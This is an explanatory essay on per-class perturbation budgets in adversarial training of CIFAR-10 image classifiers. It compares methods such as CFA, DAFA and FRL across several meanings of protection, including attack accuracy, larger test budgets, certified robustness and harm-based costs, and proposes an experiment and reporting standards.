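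RobustLT also starts all budgets at zero and increases them steadily over the first part of training. In the one tuning example they describe, Zhang and colleagues chose to spread this increase over 80% of training. The network therefore trains for a long time on nearly clean images, which might prevent the loss of clean accuracy that DAFA's budgets caused. Zhang and colleagues did find that a longer increase raises clean accuracy, though making it too long reduces robustness.

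### An experiment that would decide

None of these comparisons changes one class's budget in both directions under both losses. An experiment on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 could do it like this:

1. Train with PGD training and with TRADES, without class-specific loss weights or weight averaging, and with β fixed at 6 for TRADES.
2. Set the cat budget to 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12/255 while the other nine classes stay at 8/255.
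3. Repeat with the other nine at 6/255 and at 10/255.
4. Use the same five random seeds for every setting.
5. Test each network with AutoAttack at 8/255 at two epochs fixed in advance, one soon after the first cut in the learning rate and one at the end of training.

That makes 150 training runs, which is a lot but not unreasonable for a network this small. Saving the prediction for every test image would allow paired comparisons, which would make differences of one or two points easier to detect.

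The explanations predict different results. If the training loss is what matters, cats should do best with a smaller budget than the other classes under PGD training and a larger one under TRADES. If larger budgets help mainly by reducing overfitting, the best cat budget should be higher at the end of training than at the earlier test. If only the gap between the cat budget and the others matters, cats at 8/255 with the others at 6/255 should do about as well as cats at 10/255 with the others at 8/255. The third-class account predicts that, under PGD training with a large cat budget, the model will assign many of the newly misclassified clean cat images to classes other than "dog".

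The nearest published experiment is still the one from 2021 in which Xu and colleagues raised the budget for deer alone. Deer became more robust without losing clean accuracy. But they never set the deer budget below the others, and it isn't clear which loss they used. They describe the experiment as PGD training, yet one half of it puts a separate weight on deer's boundary error, which requires a loss that splits clean error from boundary error, as TRADES does. If the half that raised the budget also used such a loss, its result agrees with DAFA's gains under TRADES. If it used plain PGD training, its result conflicts with the harm that DAFA's budgets did to the worst class.

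## Does a smaller training budget weaken a class's protection?

If cats train at a budget below 8/255, the standard test changes them more than training ever did. CFA still protects them better than ordinary TRADES in that test. Whether this settles the matter depends on what "protection" means. It can refer to:

- how many of a class's images survive an attack at the usual test budget,
- how many survive larger attacks,
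- what someone can prove about the class, beyond the failure of known attacks,
- what users can expect for one class compared with another.

A smaller training budget can help a class in one of these senses and harm it in another.

### Accuracy at the usual test budget

Wei and colleagues compared TRADES with CFA against TRADES with ordinary weight averaging, class by class, under AutoAttack. CFA did much better on birds, cats, deer and frogs, and slightly worse on horses and ships. The spread between classes also narrowed a little. (They give its "variance" as 0.17 before and 0.15 after. These must be standard deviations of 17 and 15 points, because a true variance of 0.15 would need much more widely spread accuracies.)

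The gains and losses don't consistently match the changes in budget. In the PGD runs, CFA cut the budgets of birds, cats, deer and dogs and raised the others. If it changed them similarly in the TRADES runs, frogs improved with a larger budget, horses and ships got slightly worse with larger ones, and dogs showed no clear gain with a smaller one. CFA also changes the regularization and the averaging, which could explain much of this mismatch. Zhi and colleagues found a similar pattern for CODAT, which trains every class at 8/255. Cats and deer improved a lot, and some strong classes lost slightly.

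With TRADES, CFA also seems to reduce hard classes' budgets by only about a tenth. In one run with λ₂ = 0.4, the hard classes ended up with a regularization strength of about 6. CFA sets that strength to (0.4 + t) × 6, where t is a class's training robust accuracy, so t must have been about 60%. The budget rule in the same run then gives (0.3 + 0.6) × 8/255, or about 7.2/255. In the main results, where λ₂ is 0.5, the same accuracy would give a strength of 6.6, slightly above the usual 6. CFA therefore seems to regularize hard classes less than easy ones, but no less than ordinary TRADES does.

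A class can still be better protected at 8/255 after a cut of this size, but it may not be after a larger one. Balance Adversarial Training, which can shrink the attack on a hard image almost to zero, lowered worst-class robust accuracy when Lee and colleagues reran it. Their two-class experiment with birds and cats gives more direct evidence, because the class with the smaller training budget did worse than the other in the same test.

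That result raises the question of whether DAFA weakens the protection of the classes that cats resemble, since it cuts their budgets, as it did for dogs in the three-class example.

Lee and colleagues plot each class's accuracy before and after DAFA without giving the numbers, but the averages allow an estimate. On CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy fell by 0.75 points, or 7.5 points summed over the ten classes. If cats were the worst class at the start, they gained about 9.2 points or more, so the other nine classes together lost about 17. Several classes probably shared that loss, and dogs are unlikely to have taken most of it. No class ended below 30.5%, so dogs could have lost half of the 17 points only if they started at about 39% or higher. They were at 34% in the PGD-trained network of Xu and colleagues, though they may well have started higher with TRADES.

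Using DAFA's budgets without its loss weights took less accuracy from the other classes. Cats gained about 2.3 points and the other classes lost about 5 in total, though an error of 0.1 points in the average would change that total by a full point. The full method made a much worse trade-off on STL-10, where the worst class gained 3 points and the other nine lost about 17 in total.

### Accuracy at larger test budgets

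An attacker can use a perturbation larger than 8/255. For each test image, there is a smallest change that makes the network misclassify it, which is zero if the network already does. Robust accuracy at a given test budget is the share of images for which this smallest change is larger than the budget. A test at 8/255 therefore gives only one point on the curve of robust accuracy against budget. Two networks' curves can cross, so the network that is more accurate at 8/255 may be less accurate at another budget.

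Here are invented counts for 1,000 cat images:

| Test budget | Correct, cats trained at 8/255 | Correct, cats trained at 6/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 650 | 720 |
| 4/255 | 430 | 480 |
| 8/255 | 200 | 225 |
| 12/255 | 90 | 60 |

With the smaller training budget, the network correctly classifies 25 more cat images under attack at 8/255 and 30 fewer at 12/255. It recognizes more clean cat images, and enough of them are still classified correctly at 8/255 to produce a gain. But between 8/255 and 12/255 it loses 165 correct predictions, compared with 110 under the larger budget.

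Whether the curves cross depends on why a class improved. In the Gaussian example for DAFA, unequal budgets only move the boundary, so each class either gains at every test budget or loses at every one. The neighbour with the smaller training budget loses from 2.5 points on clean data to 3.9 points at a test budget of 0.8. A test at one budget is therefore enough to show which class gained. Under the argument for CFA, however, hard classes should recover clean accuracy in return for a weaker training attack. That trade could produce the crossing in the table, so CFA needs tests at larger budgets more than DAFA does.

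In averages over all classes, changing the training budgets can help against small perturbations and hurt against larger ones. Balaji and colleagues found that giving each image its own budget helped ImageNet networks in tests up to 8/255 and hurt them at 12/255 and above. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, mention a sharper drop on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, networks trained at a budget of 0.3 have very little robustness at 0.4.

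There is little evidence for individual classes. The papers on CFA and DAFA don't report any class's accuracy over a range of test budgets, and Xu and colleagues also normally test at 8/255. Wei and colleagues' curves for each class vary the *training* budget and keep the test budget fixed. These papers therefore don't show whether CFA leaves the cat class better or worse protected at 12/255.

The closest evidence comes from *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018). They trained a CIFAR-10 network with extra weight on errors that an attacker could cause on dog images, then varied the test budget. The network protected dogs better than the baseline at every budget they tried, and by a wider margin at larger budgets. Because they changed the loss weight and not the training budget, the result is only weak evidence about CFA. It does suggest that loss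 weights can help a class without weakening its protection against larger attacks.

### Guaranteed robustness

All of these accuracies except Zhang and Evans's were measured with attacks, so a better attack could lower them. Zhang and Evans's results are *certified*, which means there is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the prediction.

Zhang and Evans build on a proof method that replaces each neuron's response with looser linear constraints, which make the worst case easy enough to bound. The method gives a lower bound on the correct class's score minus a given wrong class's score for any perturbation within the budget. If this bound is positive for every wrong class, the image is certified.

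Certified protection also varies by class. With training that treated all errors alike, Zhang and Evans could not certify 57.2% of dog images and 35.6% of truck images on CIFAR-10, at a budget of only 2/255. They describe their method as limited to toy models. Xu and colleagues found a similar imbalance with randomized smoothing, another certified method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.

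Shah and colleagues designed GF-Score to measure certified robustness for each class in an existing network, without running any attacks. The score of an image $x$ with label $y$ is

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{p_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y} p_j(x),\; 0\Big\}$$

where $p_j(x)$ is the network's output for class $j$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the network gives a cat image 70% for "cat" and 20% for "dog", the margin is 0.5 and the score is about 0.63. Shah and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the size of the change, in the ℓ2 norm, needed to alter the prediction. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size would move each value by about 2.9/255. A class's score is the average over its images.

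They conclude that more robust models tend to have larger gaps between classes. This is true of the difference between the highest and lowest class scores, but their tables show that *relative* inequality tends to be lower in more robust models. The table shows four of their 17 CIFAR-10 models. The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality, with 0 meaning that all classes have the same score.

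| Model | Average score | Weakest class | Strongest class | Gap | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin, WideResNet, extra data | 0.526 | cat, 0.335 | automobile, 0.654 | 0.319 | 0.105 |
| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | cat, 0.218 | automobile, 0.652 | 0.435 | 0.142 |
| Engstrom2019 | 0.126 | dog, 0.024 | truck, 0.258 | 0.234 | 0.327 |
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | dog, 0.047 | horse, 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.194 |

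Shah and colleagues call Wu2020 the fairest model because its gap is the smallest. But its strongest class scores more than three times as high as its weakest, and its weakest class scores far below cats in either Augustin model. The Augustin models protect cats better, even though they are less fair by this measure.

These scores are also not guarantees, because the formula uses only the network's confidence on the unattacked image. That confidence depends on a temperature, which makes the probabilities sharper or flatter without changing which class is ranked first. When Shah and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.10 on ImageNet, one network's average score rose from 0.28 to 0.58, although its decision boundaries had not moved. At a low enough temperature, every correctly classified ImageNet image would score close to the maximum of 1.25, even if a small perturbation could change its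 classification. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing classes within a network than for proving that a class can withstand a particular attack.

Two of the five ImageNet networks have a class whose average score rounds to zero. An image scores exactly zero when another class gets at least as high a probability as the correct one, so each of these networks may rarely recognize that class even without an attack.

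Shah and colleagues did not test any network trained with FRL, CFA or DAFA. No one seems to have used certification to compare class-specific budgets with a common one, so it is an open question whether a smaller training budget weakens a class's guaranteed protection.

### Equal budgets or equal results

Giving every class the same training budget is a kind of equal treatment, but it clearly doesn't produce equal robust accuracy. With PGD training at 8/255, robust accuracy can be about 50 points higher for automobiles than for cats.

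Users have more reason to care about the resulting protection than about the training budget, which they never encounter. They also can't use a separate claim for each class, such as "cats withstand 6/255 and trucks withstand 10/255", to judge a single image. If the network answers "dog", the image may be a dog or an attacked cat, so the user doesn't know which claim applies.

Equal outcomes aren't a sufficient goal either, because a method can reach them by making the strong classes worse. Shah and colleagues suggest instead that a network should pass only if its weakest class scores above a threshold chosen for the application. Lowering the other classes' scores can't help a network pass this test.

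Equalizing one measure can also reverse a gap in another. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) gives an example with groups of people rather than image classes. (The "budget" in the title limits a difference between groups, not perturbations.) Its experiments trained small models on attacked records from Adult Income, a dataset for predicting people's incomes, while limiting the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. As the limit tightened, the group that had the lower true-positive rate (the share of actual positives that a model identifies) ended up with the higher one.

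DAFA has a milder version of this problem. Raising its scale λ from 1 to 1.5 on CIFAR-10 improved worst-class robust accuracy but lowered worst-class clean accuracy.

### When a perturbation changes the true class

A better reason for unequal budgets is that a large enough change can turn a cat into something that people would no longer call a cat. A network that still answers "cat" is then wrong, although a robustness test would count it as right. Tramèr and colleagues define the smallest such change for an image $x$ with label $y$ as

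$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \text{people assign } x+\Delta \text{ a different class from } y\}$$

Training with a budget above $\varepsilon^*(x)$ teaches the network to ignore a change that matters. If $\varepsilon^*$ is typically smaller for cats than for trucks, cats should have a smaller budget.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that changes within the budget can make people see a different digit in an MNIST image. For each of 100 digits, they looked for a nearby image of a different digit, moved the original towards it within the budget and asked 40 people to label the results. They counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the answers agreed on a new digit. At a budget of 0.4, the label changed for 37% of the images. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within the same budget, the label changed for 88%.

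They then tested a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% at that budget. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, its labels matched people's 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it covered changes that should have altered the label.

This argument probably doesn't justify CFA's cuts on CIFAR-10. A budget of 0.4 on MNIST is about 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool human labelers and that changes of 32/255 can blend one class into another, but both are at least three times the usual budget. The argument seems more relevant to FRL, which can raise a hard class's budget to 16/255. Tramèr and colleagues mention an ImageNet image in which a change of that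 size made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. But none of this work measures $\varepsilon^*$ for each class, so nobody knows whether it is smaller for cats than for trucks.

One number per class would not be enough even if someone measured it, because the direction of a change matters as well as its size. A random change of 16/255 to the same cat would make no difference to a person. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

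The distance between classes also limits their budgets. Suppose a cat image and a dog image differ by at most 15/255 in any pixel value. If both classes train at 8/255, some image lies within both budgets, and the network can't label it correctly for both. The network can be right throughout both budgets only if they add up to less than 15/255. This is a reason to cut at least one class's budget when two classes are close, but it doesn't determine whether cats or dogs should have the smaller one, and CFA and DAFA would assign it differently.

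### Protection that follows the harm

Attackers aren't bound by the budgets used in training, which is the argument against giving classes unequal budgets. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) warns that good average robustness can give a false sense of security, because an attacker can focus on the most vulnerable class. Its example is a self-driving car whose weak class is "human". If people were the hard class, CFA would train the network on weaker attacks against images of people than against images of trucks. That may still be the right choice, but justifying it requires tests showing that it makes people safer at every realistic attack budget.

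An attacker who wants a particular result may not choose the weakest class, however. Zhang and Evans point out that classifying a malicious program as harmless is worse than the reverse. They therefore describe the harm with a table of costs, in which $C_{jk}$ is the cost of an attacker making an example of class $j$ look like class $k$. Training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \alpha \sum_j \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k\neq j} C_{jk}\, e^{-J_k(x_i)}\Big)$$

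$N$ is the number of training images and $N_j$ the number in class $j$. $J_k(x_i)$ is the certified lower bound on the correct class's lead over class $k$, and α sets the weight of the robustness term. An error with zero cost adds nothing to the penalty. If $J_k$ is 1 and only one error has a nonzero cost, raising that cost from 1 to 10 raises the penalty from 0.31 to 1.54.

Every class has the same perturbation budget, and only the weights depend on how harmful each error is. The table shows Zhang and Evans's results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255. The middle columns give the share of relevant images that they could not certify against the harmful errors. With ordinary certified training, the error rate on unperturbed images was 31.8%.

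| Errors that carry a cost | Not certified, ordinary certified training | Not certified, cost-sensitive training | Clean error, cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog taken for bird | 19.9% | 1.2% | 27.9% |
| Cat taken for airplane | 9.3% | 2.6% | 28.6% |
| Dog taken for anything else | 57.2% | 28.9% | 30.7% |
| Truck taken for anything else | 35.6% | 15.4% | 31.6% |
| Any animal taken for a vehicle | 16.7% | 7.4% | 26.7% |
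| Any vehicle taken for an animal | 12.1% | 8.0% | 27.6% |

The costly errors become much rarer, and clean error falls as well. This is likely because the network no longer has to resist every other error, so it probably gives up protection against errors that have zero cost in the table. That is acceptable only if the costs are right. Zhang and Evans note that CIFAR-10 has no obvious costs, and their tasks are only illustrations.

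Budgets could also be based on harm. A designer might require a network to recognize pedestrians at 12/255 and trees at 4/255, because an attack on pedestrians is more dangerous and more worth an attacker's effort. Those would be *test* budgets, and the designer would choose whatever training budgets achieved them. FRL, CFA and DAFA consider only the network's errors or predicted probabilities, which can conflict with basing budgets on harm. For example, a rule that shrinks the hardest class's budget would do so even if that class were "pedestrian".

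### What a paper should report

A paper that claims to have kept a class's protection while cutting its training budget should say which kind of protection it means. For accuracy under attack, readers would need:

1. The final training budget of every class. Without it, they can't tell a cut to 7/255 from a cut to 4/255.
2. Clean and robust accuracy for every class, in numbers, with the spread over several training runs. An average and a worst class can hide losses among the neighbours.
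3. The same robust accuracies at several test budgets, such as 4, 8, 12 and 16/255, under a strong attack like AutoAttack.
4. A comparison network that differs only in its budgets, with the same loss weights, regularization and averaging.
5. The wrong answers that attacked images of each class receive, so that readers can apply their own costs.

Most of these measurements require no new training. Researchers can test a finished network at three more budgets by attacking the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images three more times, and the other numbers largely come from predictions they already compute. A claim about guaranteed protection would also need certified results for each class.
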